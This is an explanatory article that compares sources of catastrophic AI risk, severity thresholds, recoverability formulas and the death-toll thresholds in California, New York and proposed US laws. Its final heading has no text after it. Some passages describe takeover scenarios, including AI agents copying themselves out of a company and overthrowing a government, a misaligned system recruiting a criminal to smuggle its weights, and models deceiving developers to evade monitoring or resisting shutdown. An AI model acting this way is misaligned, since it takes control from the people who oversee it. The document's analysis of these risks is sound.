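# Severity thresholds and recoverability in comparing AI risk sources

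## The sources of AI catastrophe and what "worst" can mean

Catastrophic risk from artificial intelligence (AI) is the possibility that AI systems help cause harm on the scale of whole societies or all of humanity. Researchers usually sort the risk by its source: people who use AI as a weapon, AI systems that pursue aims nobody intended, accidents, or slow social change for which no single actor is to blame. Which source is worst depends on the measure used, which might be the number of deaths, the chance of human extinction, or the loss of humanity's control over its future. The ranking also depends on whether the survivors could ever recover.

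A public argument in September 2026 showed how easily these measures are confused. Jacob Coxon, who had spent three years doing research at OpenAI and Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic on 8 September and wrote that the people developing AI "earnestly believe" it could kill everyone before about 2030. Evan Hubinger, who leads Anthropic's work on alignment (getting AI systems to pursue the aims their developers intend), agreed that AI "could kill all humans" and put the chance at ">10% within the next decade". Maxwell reported in *Anthropic Researcher Says There's 10% Chance of AI Killing 'All Humans'* (2026) that Hubinger rated the risk from existing models as low and was worried about later systems that improve themselves.

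Two later statements described slightly different outcomes. Samuel Marks, another safety researcher at Anthropic, wrote in a personal capacity that AI developers believe their technology could cause "human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)". *Are We Cooked?* (Revkin, 2026) reproduced his post in full. Paul Christiano, a long-established alignment researcher who had just joined the board of OpenAI's nonprofit, warned of "catastrophic and irreversible loss of control" in *Personal statement on joining the OpenAI board* (Christiano, 2026). He estimated the risk at 4% over the next year and 15% over the next three, and said these were subjective beliefs that did not come from a model.

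The press treated all this as one warning. Chivers (2026) reported Christiano's statement under the headline *Top AI pioneers reaffirm Anthropic researcher's human extinction warning*, but Christiano's 15% is a probability of losing control. On deaths, Christiano claims only that "most people could die" if humanity permanently loses control of a superintelligence (an AI far more capable than people). That falls short of extinction, and "could" doesn't specify how likely it is. Hubinger's figure covers ten years and Christiano's covers three, so the two numbers don't show which of them thinks extinction is more likely.

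Critics objected to the wording. Benthall (2026), in *the potential of AI to cause human extinction (or similarly bad outcomes)*, found Marks's parenthesis grimly funny and asked what outcomes are similarly bad to human extinction. Marcus (2026), in *No, Anderson Cooper, AI is not going to kill all humans*, argued that even if a superintelligent system wants to take over the world, someone still has to explain how that leads to everyone's death, a question Marcus had never seen handled with any sophistication. This is a fair objection to Hubinger's sentence, but it mostly doesn't apply to Christiano's, since a takeover that spares billions of people doesn't require explaining how everyone dies.

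Estimates of "p(doom)", insiders' shorthand for the probability that AI ends in disaster, have the same problem. Scribner (2026), in *Here's how AI could kill us all*, lists about 20% from Elon Musk, 10% to 25% from Anthropic's chief executive Dario Amodei and 99.99% from the safety researcher Roman Yampolskiy. The article notes that some people mean literal extinction by "doom", while others include the collapse of civilisation or a loss of control over society. Some of the spread is probably real disagreement about AI, but readers can't tell from the figures how much of it comes from people answering different questions.

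### Four places where the harm can start

In *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (Shah, Irpan and colleagues, 2025), Google DeepMind groups severe risks by what drives the harm, because that determines which countermeasures might work.

In **misuse**, a person deliberately uses AI to cause harm. Suppose a small group wants to start a pandemic but has no virologist. An AI model supplies the missing expertise, and the group releases an engineered virus. The model has done what its users asked. Grey and Segerie (2025) argue in *The AI Risk Spectrum* that misuse is dangerous because one motivated person with AI help might do what used to take a team of experts and a lot of money.

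**Misalignment** means that an AI system pursues aims its developers and users did not intend. Shah and colleagues add that the system causes the harm knowingly, though they count biases that training has made instinctive as "knowing". Häggström (2026), in *Timelines are getting crazy short*, summarises a scenario from Christiano in which a swarm of AI agents working inside an AI company gains effective control of the company and copies itself outside it. Billions of copies then take over the infrastructure of the Internet and overthrow the US government. An AI takeover occurs when misaligned systems gain effectively all power over the world, whether or not people die.

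**Accidents**, which Shah and colleagues call mistakes, involve no adversary. Their example is an AI agent that runs a power grid, does not know that a transmission line needs maintenance, overloads the line and burns it out. A similar failure across a continent in midwinter could kill many people, but engineers would still be there to rebuild the grid. Shah and colleagues expect severe harm from mistakes to be significantly less likely than severe harm from misuse or misalignment, because testing and other ordinary safety engineering have already made human mistakes on that scale extremely rare. Grey and Segerie treat accidents as something that makes every other risk worse, rather than as a separate category.

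The remaining source is **structural risk**, harm that arises from competition, dependence or many interacting systems. Changing one person's behaviour or fixing one system would not have prevented it. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* (Sienicki and Sienicki, 2026) describes one route, in which institutions hand over consequential decisions to automated systems because the systems are faster or more reliable. Each handover is reasonable on its own. Together, they can gradually weaken the bodies through which people once contested decisions or changed course, until humans hold formal authority but have very little influence.

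Real cases will often combine several sources of risk. Shah and colleagues imagine a case of both misuse and misalignment, in which a misaligned system recruits a criminal to help smuggle out its own weights (the numbers that make up the trained model). This overlap matters when comparing risks because a forecaster who adds up separate estimates for each source may count such a case twice.

### Where it can end

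None of the four sources leads to one fixed outcome, and the terms for outcomes are less settled than their users tend to assume. A Cambridge review, *Extinction of the human species* (2025), notes that global catastrophic risk has no single precise definition. A severity threshold is the least harm, in deaths, money or lost control, at which an event counts as a catastrophe. Grey and Segerie set theirs at roughly 10% of the world's population, and they count people affected, so mass unemployment could qualify without any deaths. Laws, companies and forecasting surveys each use a different threshold.

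"Existential catastrophe" has a firmer history. Bostrom's *Existential Risks* (2002) classified risks by how many people they affect and how severely, and used recoverability to divide the severity scale. People can recover from an endurable disaster or find ways to cope with it, while a terminal one annihilates its victims or cripples them irreversibly. Existential risks are both global and terminal. Bostrom's examples of endurable disasters are a world war fought with conventional weapons and a Nazi-style Reich that lasts a decade. Both would be horrible, but humanity could eventually recover from either. Grey and Segerie count a stable totalitarian regime that nobody can remove as an existential outcome. Two regimes that govern in the same way could therefore fall on opposite sides of the line because only one of them ends.

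*Existential Risk Prevention as Global Priority* (Bostrom, 2013) gives the later and more widely used definition of existential risk, which covers the premature extinction of Earth-originating intelligent life and the "permanent and drastic destruction of its potential for desirable future development". Extinction is one of the paper's four classes of existential risk. In the other three, humanity survives but never reaches the technology it could have had, reaches it in an irreparably flawed form, or reaches it without such flaws and then ruins its prospects. Bostrom judged these three to be comparable in seriousness to extinction because they too could eliminate nearly all the value the future might have held.

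That is the standard reply to Benthall's question, but it depends on Bostrom's assumption, made for the sake of argument, that a life has the same value whenever it is lived and whether or not the person exists yet. Someone who cares mainly about people alive now can reject that assumption and deny that a comfortable, stagnant world is nearly as bad as a dead one.

Toby Ord defines an existential catastrophe as "the destruction of humanity's longterm potential", as quoted in Convergence Analysis' *Are existential risks just about humanity?*. In *The precipice*, Ord (2020) divides these catastrophes into extinction, a collapse from which civilisation never recovers, and an "unrecoverable dystopia" in which civilisation stays intact but in a terrible form with little or no value.

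Extinction is harder to define than it sounds. Greaves points out in *Concepts of existential catastrophe* that humanity will eventually die out whatever anyone does, because the universe will run down, so only early extinction can be a catastrophe. The definition also depends on who counts as humanity. Bostrom used the word to mean Earth-originating intelligent life, which would include an AI that killed every person and survived. On that reading, the event is existential only if the AI's future would be worth far less than the one humans would have had. Sienicki and Sienicki avoid this question by defining extinction as having no living members of *Homo sapiens*. Extinction likewise means the death of all humans here, although some forecasts also include a fall to a few thousand survivors.

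Permanent disempowerment is the loss of humanity's influence over its own future with no realistic way to regain it. Sienicki and Sienicki list it as a separate endpoint alongside extinction and irreversible collapse, and they allow that disempowered people might be numerous, healthy and rich. Such a world fits awkwardly into Ord's scheme. It has more than "little or no value" to the people in it, and whether it counts as an unrecoverable dystopia depends on how much self-government is worth. Determining what would make the loss permanent is a separate and harder problem.

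Three invented cases show how far the measures can come apart.

A plague that killed a third of humanity, about 2.7 billion people, would be the deadliest event in recorded history. But if the survivors kept their farms, knowledge and governments, it would not be an existential catastrophe under Bostrom's definition or Ord's. Europe recovered from the Black Death, which killed about a third of its population.

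In the next case, AI systems take over every army, power grid and government in a week, and nobody dies. People go on living in their own homes, possibly better than before, but they never again make any important decisions. Measured by deaths, the severity is zero. By Christiano's measure, this is the outcome to fear, and by Bostrom's it is existential if the AI systems waste most of humanity's potential.

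The last hypothetical case is a war that kills more than 99% of humanity. The 50 million survivors are scattered, poor and without industry, but they govern themselves. Whether this is an existential catastrophe depends on whether their descendants rebuild, which may take centuries to find out. Sienicki and Sienicki insist that a failure to recover by a particular date does not prove that recovery is impossible.

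### Likelihood, severity and reversal

Anyone who calls one AI risk worse than another is answering at least one of three questions. How likely is the event? How bad would it be? Could people undo it afterwards? Existing frameworks put the matter of undoing in different places, which is one reason it tends to drop out of sight. Bostrom in 2002 folded it into intensity. Benthall uses a formula from risk analysis,

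R = H × E × V,

where H is the probability of a hazard, E the value exposed to it and V how vulnerable that exposed value is. No term in it stands for recovery. Permanence comes in only through E, if the analyst counts all the lives that would otherwise have followed until the sun burns out.

Sienicki and Sienicki give recovery a term of its own. Let p be the probability of a civilisation-scale catastrophe, and Q the probability that humanity, once the catastrophe has happened, still avoids all three permanent endpoints (extinction, irreversible collapse and permanent disempowerment). The probability of an existential outcome by way of a catastrophe is then

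p × (1 − Q).

Recoverability can reverse a ranking of risks, as a hypothetical example shows. If an engineered pandemic has a 10% chance of happening and humanity would recover from it 99 times in 100, its existential risk is 0.1 × 0.01, or 0.1%. If an AI takeover has a 2% chance of happening and a 50% chance of being reversed, its existential risk is 0.02 × 0.5, or 1%. The pandemic is five times as likely to happen but a tenth as likely to cause permanent loss. Two people could agree on all these figures and still disagree about which risk is worse, if one compares how likely the events are and the other compares their existential risk.

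Sienicki and Sienicki note that the formula covers only existential outcomes that pass through a catastrophe, so a second term must be added for those that don't. Gradual disempowerment, a form of structural risk, belongs in that second term. An analyst who looks only for disasters will score it at zero, even though it might leave humanity permanently out of power. Accidents are nearly the opposite, since small ones are frequent and most leave people able to repair the damage.

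In a November interview (Patel, 2026, *Paul Christiano*), Christiano gave a 1 in 3 chance that, without a slowdown, AI powerful enough to overthrow the government could exist within a year. This is the probability of a capability, so it is compatible with the lower 4% chance he gave in September of losing control over the same length of time. A system able to overthrow a government might never try, or might fail. His remark in the same interview that "it would be hard for humanity to recover" is about Q, but it doesn't include a figure.

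### A source is not an outcome

Misuse and misalignment can each lead to a pandemic or a takeover, although the literature conventionally pairs misuse with pandemics and misalignment with takeovers. A misaligned AI can release a pathogen, either as a step towards taking control or for some other purpose of its own. A person can use perfectly obedient AI systems to seize power permanently, and humanity then loses control of its future through misuse, even though no system is misaligned.

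Benthall finds it strange to worry about AI and neglect epidemiology and disarmament, because in the scenarios people describe, a virus or a nuclear weapon does the killing. This seems right about the killing itself, since vaccines and surveillance help against an engineered virus whoever made it. But if an AI system released the virus and is still running, the survivors would face not only the disease, as they would after a terrorist attack, but also a capable opponent that may have plans for what comes next.

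## How moving the threshold changes the ranking

Comparing AI risks by deaths requires choosing how many deaths count as a catastrophe, and that choice can decide which risk ranks first. At a low threshold, a danger that often kills dozens of people but almost never kills millions will look more serious than one that rarely strikes but kills millions when it does. A high threshold reverses that order.

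Insurers handle this with exceedance probability, the chance that an event causes at least a given amount of harm. Suppose a river has a 10% chance each year of a flood costing at least $1 million and a 1% chance of one costing at least $100 million. An exceedance curve plots this chance for every size of loss. It can't rise as losses grow, because any flood that costs at least $100 million also costs at least $1 million. The return period, as in *Categorizing and Harmonizing Natural, Technological, and Socio-Economic Perils*, is one divided by the yearly probability, so the 1% flood is a 100-year flood. For AI risks, harm can be measured in deaths instead of dollars.

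### Two curves that cross

The numbers in this example are invented. They cover some fixed period, and each source strikes at most once. Misuse has a 60% chance of killing at least 50 people, and beyond that the chance falls as a power law:

P(at least x deaths) = 0.6 × (x/50)^-0.25

Under a power law, multiplying the death toll by a given factor always cuts the probability by the same proportion. Here a 16-fold rise in deaths halves the probability, whether the rise is from 50 to 800 or from 500,000 to 8 million. The exponent here is 0.25, and a larger one would mean a steeper fall and fewer giant events.

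AI takeover has a 9% chance of killing at least 50 people and the same chance of killing at least 10 million. Its curve is flat because, in this example, a takeover that kills 50 people always goes on to kill 10 million or more.

| Deaths, at least | Misuse | Takeover |
|---|---|---|
| 50 | 60% | 9% |
| 5,000 | 19% | 9% |
| 100,000 | 9% | 9% |
| 1 million | 5% | 9% |
| 10 million | 2.8% | 9% |

The sources change places where the curves meet:

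0.6 × (x/50)^-0.25 = 0.09

(x/50)^0.25 = 0.6 / 0.09 ≈ 6.67

x/50 ≈ 6.67^4 ≈ 1,975

x ≈ 99,000 deaths

With the threshold at 1,000 deaths, misuse ranks first. At 1 million, takeover does.

The crossing point depends heavily on the exponent. For an exponent a, it is 50 × 6.67^(1/a) deaths, which comes to about 660,000 for an exponent of 0.2, 28,000 for 0.3 and 2,200 for 0.5. With an exponent of 0.15, misuse is still ahead at 10 million deaths.

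The height of the takeover line matters just as much. With the original exponent, doubling the chance of a deadly takeover to 18% lowers the crossing to about 6,200 deaths, and halving it to 4.5% raises the crossing to 1.6 million. Below 2.8%, the takeover line stays lower throughout the range. So if a forecaster's takeover estimate could be off by a factor of two in either direction, which is modest uncertainty for a question like this, the crossing could fall anywhere within a roughly 250-fold range.

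### Why the shapes may differ

Wars and epidemics grow by multiplication, which tends to produce many small cases and a few enormous ones. *Escalation dynamics and the severity of wars* (Clauset, Walter and colleagues, 2025) compared the number of battle deaths in each year of a conflict with the number in the year before. A tenfold or even hundredfold jump was about as likely as an equally large drop. Most wars therefore stay small, while a few escalate several times and become huge. The median interstate war since 1823 killed 7,900 people in battle, and the Second World War killed 16.6 million. Civil wars tend to de-escalate once they get very large, which helps explain why fewer of them become huge.

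An epidemic multiplies in a similar way, since each case can infect several more people and most outbreaks die out early. An attacker who used AI to make a contagious virus would start such a process. Accidents probably have a similar curve, because small failures are common and only a few spread through connected systems.

Takeover may be closer to all-or-nothing. Either people stop the AI system early, perhaps with few deaths, or it gains so much power that they can no longer stop it. A takeover need not kill anyone, so the chance of any takeover may be well above the 9% in the example, which is the chance of one that kills millions.

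The line is also flat partly because the definition of a takeover leaves out failed attempts, even one that kills 5,000 people. Such an attempt would still count as harm from misalignment, so a curve for misalignment as a whole would start higher on the left and slope downwards. *Dimensional Characterization and Pathway Modeling for Catastrophic AI Risks* (Chin, 2025) treats sudden and gradual loss of control as separate risks. The flat line is a reasonable guess for the sudden kind, but gradual loss of control could involve almost any number of deaths along the way.

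### What past wars, attacks and epidemics can tell us

Researchers have measured how fast these curves fall for several kinds of disaster. Many report the exponent for the probability of a death toll of exactly x, which is one higher than the exponent of the exceedance curve. The figures below are all for the exceedance curve.

*On the frequency and severity of interstate wars* (Clauset, 2019) studied 95 wars between 1823 and 2003 and found an exponent of about 0.53 above 7,061 battle deaths, so a war ten times as deadly is only about 3.4 times as rare. Terrorist attacks become rarer much faster as severity rises. *Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events* (Clauset and Woodard, 2013) studied 13,274 deadly attacks and found an exponent of about 1.4, so an attack ten times as deadly is 25 times as rare. The 9/11 attack was nearly six times as deadly as the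 next largest, but the paper puts the chance of at least one attack that large between 1968 and 2007 at 11% to 35%.

Some of the gap between war and terrorism comes from what counts as one event. *Toward a Unified Understanding of Casualty Distributions in Human Conflict* (2019) gives exponents of roughly 0.5 to 0.7 for whole wars but about 1.5 for clashes within a war, close to the figure for terrorist attacks. A forecaster who counts each AI-assisted attack separately should therefore expect a steeper curve than one who counts a whole campaign as one event.

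The evidence on epidemics is less settled. Cirillo and Taleb (2020), in *Tail Risk of Contagious Diseases*, examined 72 epidemics since 429 BC and concluded that their death tolls have an extremely heavy tail, so giant events are far more common than under a bell curve. Corral (2020), in *Tail of the distribution of fatalities in epidemics*, reanalysed the same data and fitted a power law with an exponent of 0.34 above about 33,000 deaths. But a log-normal curve, whose tail falls off faster, fitted at least as well. Based on Corral's fitted values, about 1.7% of epidemics that kill at least 1,000 people would go on to kill a billion under the power law, against roughly 0.25% under the log-normal. We can't tell from the data which curve is right, because no epidemic on record has killed anywhere near a billion people.

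Even the exponent of 0.34 isn't stable. Corral's *Scientific comment on "Tail risk of contagious diseases"* (2020) shows that it rises as the analysis drops more of the smaller epidemics. The list of epidemics is also clearly incomplete, since the Black Death is its only entry between 735 and 1485.

All these exponents are larger than the 0.25 in the invented example. An exponent of 0.34 would move the crossing from 100,000 deaths to about 13,000, Clauset's 0.53 would move it to 1,800, and the terrorism exponent would move it to just under 200. If AI misuse resembled past violence or disease, and the other numbers stayed the same, takeover would therefore become the more likely source at a far lower death toll.

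There are good reasons not to rely on that result. *Intensity and frequency of extreme novel epidemics* (Marani, Katul and colleagues, 2021) found an exponent of 0.71 for 395 epidemics between 1600 and 1945, but it measured deaths per year as a share of world population, so its figure isn't comparable with Corral's. It also excluded epidemics that vaccines or treatments had ended, and all those after 1945. The shape of its curve stayed steady over the centuries while the number of epidemics per year varied ninefold. AI could likewise make attacks more frequent without changing how deadly they are relative to one another, or it could change both.

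A curve that fits one range of death tolls can also fail in another. In *Base Rates for Catastrophe*, Steinhardt estimates that events killing at least 1% of humanity within a decade happen in about 2% of years, and events killing 10% in about 0.2%. These rates follow a power law with an exponent of 1, which, extended to smaller death tolls, predicts an event killing 0.1% of humanity in about 20% of years. Steinhardt found one in only 8%. Only two events on Steinhardt's list killed more than 10% of humanity, both plagues from before 1500.

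Millett and Snyder-Beattie (2017), in *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity*, extrapolated to a much higher death toll, using what they call a "naive power law extrapolation". They took an exponent of 0.5 from earlier work on biological and chemical terrorism and estimated that 0.0014% of attacks would kill more than 5 billion people. The 2001 anthrax letters, probably the best-known recent attack, killed five. Replacing their exponent with Clauset and Woodard's 1.4 for terrorism in general reduces the estimate by a factor of about 500 million. Because the estimate depends so heavily on the exponent, it is a weak basis for ranking risks.

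### Expected deaths can give a different ranking

A threshold treats every event above it alike, so an attack that kills 60 people counts the same as one that kills 60 million. Using expected deaths, the probability-weighted average death toll, avoids this. Expected deaths equal the area under the exceedance curve.

If neither source in the invented example can kill more than 10 million people, misuse has about 380,000 expected deaths and takeover has 900,000. Takeover then ranks first by expected deaths, even though misuse is almost seven times as likely to kill at least 50 people.

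But the cap of 10 million was arbitrary. If the misuse curve instead extends to the world's 8 billion people, its expected deaths rise to about 57 million, and three quarters of that comes from a 0.5% chance of killing everyone. A takeover that killed people on this scale would have to kill about 630 million on average to match it. Misuse could therefore lead at 50 deaths, fall behind at 1 million, and lead again on expected deaths, because of the part of the curve that nobody has observed.

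Something similar happens with real estimates. In *Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism*, Righetti (2025) models lone attackers who start epidemics that kill at least 10,000 people. In one scenario, where AI coaches them through the laboratory work and the planning, the yearly chance of such an epidemic is 1.05% and the expected deaths are 14,000 a year. In a second scenario, where AI also helps to discover new viruses, the chance rises only to 1.3%, but the expected deaths nearly quadruple to 52,000.

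Righetti bases the severity of these epidemics largely on natural ones, so his severity distribution has the same heavy tail. Most of the historical and survey estimates he compares imply an average of 1 million to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million lowers that range to between 0.4 million and 1.1 million.

This is the main weakness of expected deaths as a measure. Among Cirillo and Taleb's 72 epidemics, the median death toll is 76,000 and the average is 4.9 million. With an exponent below 1, the average would be infinite if the number of possible victims were unlimited. Cirillo and Taleb cap deaths at the world population and raise their estimate of the average to 7 million, because the largest possible epidemics haven't happened yet. *On Single Point Forecasts for Fat-Tailed Variables* (2020) points out that the average of such a distribution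 lies so far out that people almost never observe it.

Anterola, Ball and colleagues (2026), in *Harmonizing AI Safety Thresholds*, still prefer expected harm for setting limits on misuse. They calculate it by multiplying the number of attempts per year by the chance of success and the harm per success, which lets outsiders compare companies that describe dangerous capabilities in different words. For biological attacks, however, they conclude that there is too little evidence to support a number. They don't use expected harm for AI that automates AI research, a capability they connect with loss of control, because it has no single path to harm that they could model.

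Expected deaths is the better measure in principle for anyone who cares about each death equally, but reporting the chances of passing several widely spaced thresholds is more informative in practice because it shows which part of a ranking depends on the extreme tail.

### The objection that the tail is made up

No AI takeover has ever happened, so a critic can fairly say that the 9% line isn't based on any measurement and that its flat shape was chosen to produce a crossing. Insurers also use simulations, but their traditional models start from a few hundred historical records and expand them into tens of thousands of artificial events, according to *From Manual Construction to AI-Driven Scenario Emergence* (2026).

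Carpenter, Ezell and colleagues (2025) argue in *Dark Speculation* that analysts of advanced AI face a more basic problem than missing data. They can't assign probabilities to harms they haven't imagined, and they tend to imagine harms like those they have already seen.

However, relying only on the historical record can also mislead. *Discussion of "Estimating the historical and future probabilities of large terrorist events"* (2014) gives the example of a forecaster in 1864, who would have expected no assassinations of US presidents in office over the next 40 years, when in fact there were three. The absence of past takeovers is similarly poor evidence that the risk is zero, especially when the systems that could attempt one are new.

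The objection also applies to misuse. Nobody has measured the chance that an AI-assisted attack kills 10 million people, and the fitted curves for terrorism and disease only make that part of the graph look better supported by evidence than it is.

Carpenter and colleagues propose that one group write detailed disaster scenarios and a separate group of insurance underwriters estimate their probability and cost. US insurers already do something similar for terrorism. For example, a government exercise asked them to estimate their losses from an imaginary car bomb that scatters radioactive caesium over Atlanta. Steinhardt looks for features that AI shares with past causes of mass death, such as the ability to copy itself and to coordinate in pursuit of power. Both methods give forecasters reasons to raise or lower an estimate that is still a judgement.

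The critic is therefore right that nobody knows where the curves cross, but two comparisons are enough to show that they do cross. If misuse is more likely than takeover to kill at least 50 people, and takeover is more likely than misuse to kill at least 10 million, the ranking must change at some threshold in between, whatever the shapes of the curves. Forecasters can judge both comparisons directly, without assuming a power law.

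## Thresholds used by laws, companies and forecasters

California and New York set the threshold for an AI catastrophe at more than 50 people killed or seriously injured. The best-known forecasting tournament on human extinction used a threshold of 10% of humanity, or about 800 million deaths. Some company policies give no number, and most of those that do fall between these two.

California's SB 53 applies to developers of "frontier" models, meaning those trained with more than 10^26 computing operations (AGORA, *California SB 53 September 2025*, 2025). New York's RAISE Act copies the California law's definition of catastrophic risk almost word for word (New York State Senate, *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*). New York's governor signed the final version in March 2026, and it takes effect on 1 January 2027 (*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*). The *FRONTIER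 Act* (US House of Representatives, 2026) would apply the same numbers nationwide. Congressman Jay Obernolte's office announced the bill in July with sponsors from both parties (Office of Congressman Jay Obernolte, 2026), and LegiScan lists it as pending in committee (*US HB9925*, 2026).

Developers of general-purpose AI can sign an EU code of practice to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The code names types of risk but does not set a death toll as a threshold. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind each publish a safety framework and sometimes revise it, so the table gives a date for each version.

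Researchers also need thresholds. Chin uses several million deaths. The Forecasting Research Institute, which studies how well people predict long-range risks, ran the tournament that used the 10% threshold, and counted a fall in the human population below 5,000 as extinction. In a separate study of AI risk, it added "unrecoverable collapse", which Jhrosenberg, one of its researchers, explained on the Effective Altruism Forum.

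| Threshold | People | Money | Loss of control |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 (California, enacted 2025) | More than 50 killed or seriously injured | More than $1 billion of property | Counts as catastrophic only with the harm in the other columns; reportable if it injures anyone |
| RAISE Act (New York, from January 2027) | Same | Same, leaving out falls in share value | Same |
| FRONTIER Act (US House, proposed July 2026) | Same | Same, leaving out falls in share value | Same, but reportable even if nobody is hurt |
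| EU code of practice (2025) | No figure | No figure | One of four named risks |
| OpenAI (April 2025 version) | Thousands killed or gravely injured | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No separate clause; tracks AI self-improvement |
| Anthropic (2023 version) | Thousands killed | Hundreds of billions of dollars | No separate clause; tests for autonomy |
| Google DeepMind (September 2025 version) | No figure | No figure | Covers models that resist direction or shutdown |
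| Chin | Several million killed | None | Severe disruption of the global order also counts |
| Forecasting tournament, catastrophe | 10% of humanity killed within five years | None | None |
| Forecasting tournament, extinction | Fewer than 5,000 people left | None | None |
| Unrecoverable collapse | Under 1 million people for a million years | Or world output under $1 trillion a year for as long | None |

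The tournament's 10% threshold is about 16 million times the lowest death toll in the table. In the previous section's invented example, the ranking of misuse and takeover reversed at about 99,000 deaths, which is above the companies' thresholds and below the researchers'. If the real curves cross near that point, a legislator who worries most about misuse and a forecaster who worries most about takeover could both be right by their own definitions.

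### What the fifty leaves out

Although their threshold is as low as 50, the state laws leave out many serious accidents and attacks involving AI. Under SB 53, a catastrophic risk is a "foreseeable and material" risk that a frontier model will materially contribute to the harm, and the model must also do one of three things: give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon; evade the control of its developer or user; or act without meaningful human oversight to carry out a cyberattack or do something that would be murder, assault, extortion or theft if a person did it.

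Under California's SB 53, an escape from control that hurts nobody and destroys little property is not a catastrophic risk, because the statute also requires casualties or major property damage. Summaries of the law can omit this requirement. Future of Privacy Forum's *California's SB 53* lists the casualties and the evasion of control as alternatives, which would make any escape a catastrophic risk.

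The conduct requirement excludes many events that a low threshold would otherwise include. If an AI agent overloads a power line by mistake in midwinter and 60 people freeze to death, the accident probably falls outside the definition, because the agent has not evaded anyone's control and an honest mistake is not murder. A conventional bombing that kills 60 people probably falls outside it too, even if a chatbot helped design the bomb. The definition may also exclude an attack on hospital computers in which a criminal directs a model step by step, because a human supervised the model throughout. The FRONTIER Act addresses that last case by adding cyber weapons to the list of weapons.

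The definition fits takeover awkwardly. If AI systems seized every army and power grid without killing anyone, the casualty clause would not apply, but the money clause almost certainly would, because the systems would have taken more than $1 billion of property. The definition would then treat the takeover as a very large theft. It does not mark it as worse than a cyberattack that costs a bank $2 billion and leaves everyone in charge of their own affairs.

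The laws' reporting rules come closest to treating loss of control as a harm in itself. Each law has a second category, the "critical safety incident", which developers must report to the authorities. In California and New York this includes any loss of control that injures even one person. Developers have 15 days to report it in California and 72 hours in New York. The US House of Representatives bill drops the injury requirement, so losing control of a model is reportable even if nobody is hurt. However, the bill's definitions don't include "loss of control", and it's unclear whether a coding agent that ignores an instruction and deletes some files would count.

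All three texts also cover a model that deceives its developer to get around monitoring, even if no one is hurt, provided the deception shows a materially higher catastrophic risk and didn't happen in a test designed to provoke it. For anyone worried about misalignment, this clause probably matters more than the figure of 50, because it could bring such deception to light before a takeover attempt.

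### A single incident, and who caused it

An earlier draft of SB 53 set the threshold at more than 100 people killed or seriously injured in a "single incident, scheme, or course of conduct", according to MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047*. The final law lowered the number to 50 and limited the threshold to a single incident, as the California State Assembly recorded in its analysis of the late amendments.

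Removing the references to a scheme and a course of conduct may have loosened the law more than halving the number tightened it. Suppose a group uses an AI model to plan ten nerve-gas attacks in ten cities over a year, and each kills 20 people. The draft would have counted 200 deaths. Under the enacted text, each attack falls short of 50 unless a court decides that all ten were one incident. Counting single incidents instead of campaigns therefore makes the world look safer. The data on violence in the previous section showed a similar effect: as death tolls rise, separate clashes become rare much faster than whole wars do.

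The requirement that harm come from a single incident covers some sources of risk better than others. An engineered virus that kills people in a hundred countries over two years could plausibly count as one incident, because it began with one release. Structural risk has no single starting event, so there may never be an incident if thousands of automated systems in hospitals, courts and markets each contribute to a few deaths, or if officials slowly hand over decisions until nobody can take them back. Lowering the threshold from 50 to five, or to any other number, therefore wouldn't make these laws cover gradual disempowerment.

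The need to attribute harm to a model further limits which risks SB 53 covers. Investigators could bring an AI-assisted epidemic under the law only if they traced the outbreak to a deliberate release, the release to a person, and that person's expertise to a particular frontier model. They would also have to show that the model provided more than information already public in substantially similar form, which the law excludes. This would be difficult, but feasible if the police found the attacker's laptop with the conversations still on it. It is hard to see what the equivalent evidence would be for a society's growing dependence on AI.

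New York's earlier bill had a stricter causal test. The Future of Privacy Forum notes that the harm had to be a "probable consequence" of the developer's activities. That test would have been hard to meet in misuse cases, because most users of a model never attack anyone. Cooley's *New York’s Frontier AI Law Gets a California Makeover* (2026) describes how the amendments replaced the old definition with California's, which requires only a material contribution. Under the amended act, a developer can still argue that another person, entity or factor was responsible.

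### Why legislators might choose low numbers

The findings at the start of SB 53 mention hacking, biological attacks and loss of control, but they don't explain why the threshold is 50. The way the laws work suggests some reasons.

A legal threshold is only useful if there is still a court to apply it. California can fine a company up to $1 million for breaking its own safety framework, and New York can fine up to $1 million for a first violation and $3 million for later ones. Such fines might influence a company that failed to report a dangerous model, but they would be far too small a response to the death of 10% of humanity, and there might be no one able to collect them. The state laws are therefore mainly useful before a disaster, because they require companies to assess risks and publish what they do about them. A lower severity threshold means that companies have to assess more risks.

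Insurers, like courts, need an event with a beginning, an end and a cause. The US government's backstop for terrorism insurance depends on officials certifying that an event was an act of terrorism, and the Casualty Actuarial Society's *The TRIA Challenge Revisited* examines whether that procedure can cope with catastrophic cyberterrorism. If certification is already doubtful for a cyberattack, it would not work for a slow loss of human influence. This doesn't prove that legislators had insurers in mind, but both courts and insurers know how to use a rule built around single incidents.

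A draft bill that Anthropic circulated in Congress in October 2026 uses the same figure for a different purpose. Politico obtained the confidential text, according to TechSpot's *Anthropic wants AI models blocked only if they threaten over $1 billion* (2026). Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026) reports that the draft would let the government block the release of a model that imminently risked killing or injuring more than 50 people or causing over $1 billion in damage. Critics quoted in Tech Times UK's *Anthropic's AI Bill* (2026) objected that technology firms would be dictating acceptable body counts.

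This objection would be unfair to SB 53, where falling below 50 mostly means a lighter duty to assess and report. It is stronger against a rule about when the government may intervene, because a model expected to kill 40 people would stay on sale unless some other law applied. Even so, the word "imminently" may restrict the government more than the threshold does. Officials can sometimes show that a planned attack with a known weapon is imminent, but they would have much less evidence of imminence for a model that might one day seize power. By the time that danger is obvious, it may be too late to block the model.

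Some proposals rely less on the number of deaths. The FRONTIER Act keeps the threshold of 50 but includes a test of whether a model's expected benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, taking into account how likely and how large both are. It therefore treats a risk to 60 people differently from a risk to 60 million. Rozen (2026), in *US senators weigh requiring AI giants to commit to preventing catastrophe*, reported that Senate negotiators were debating a requirement for companies to show that they take reasonable precautions against harm. Such a requirement could apply to harm of any size.

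### Does a low threshold favour misuse?

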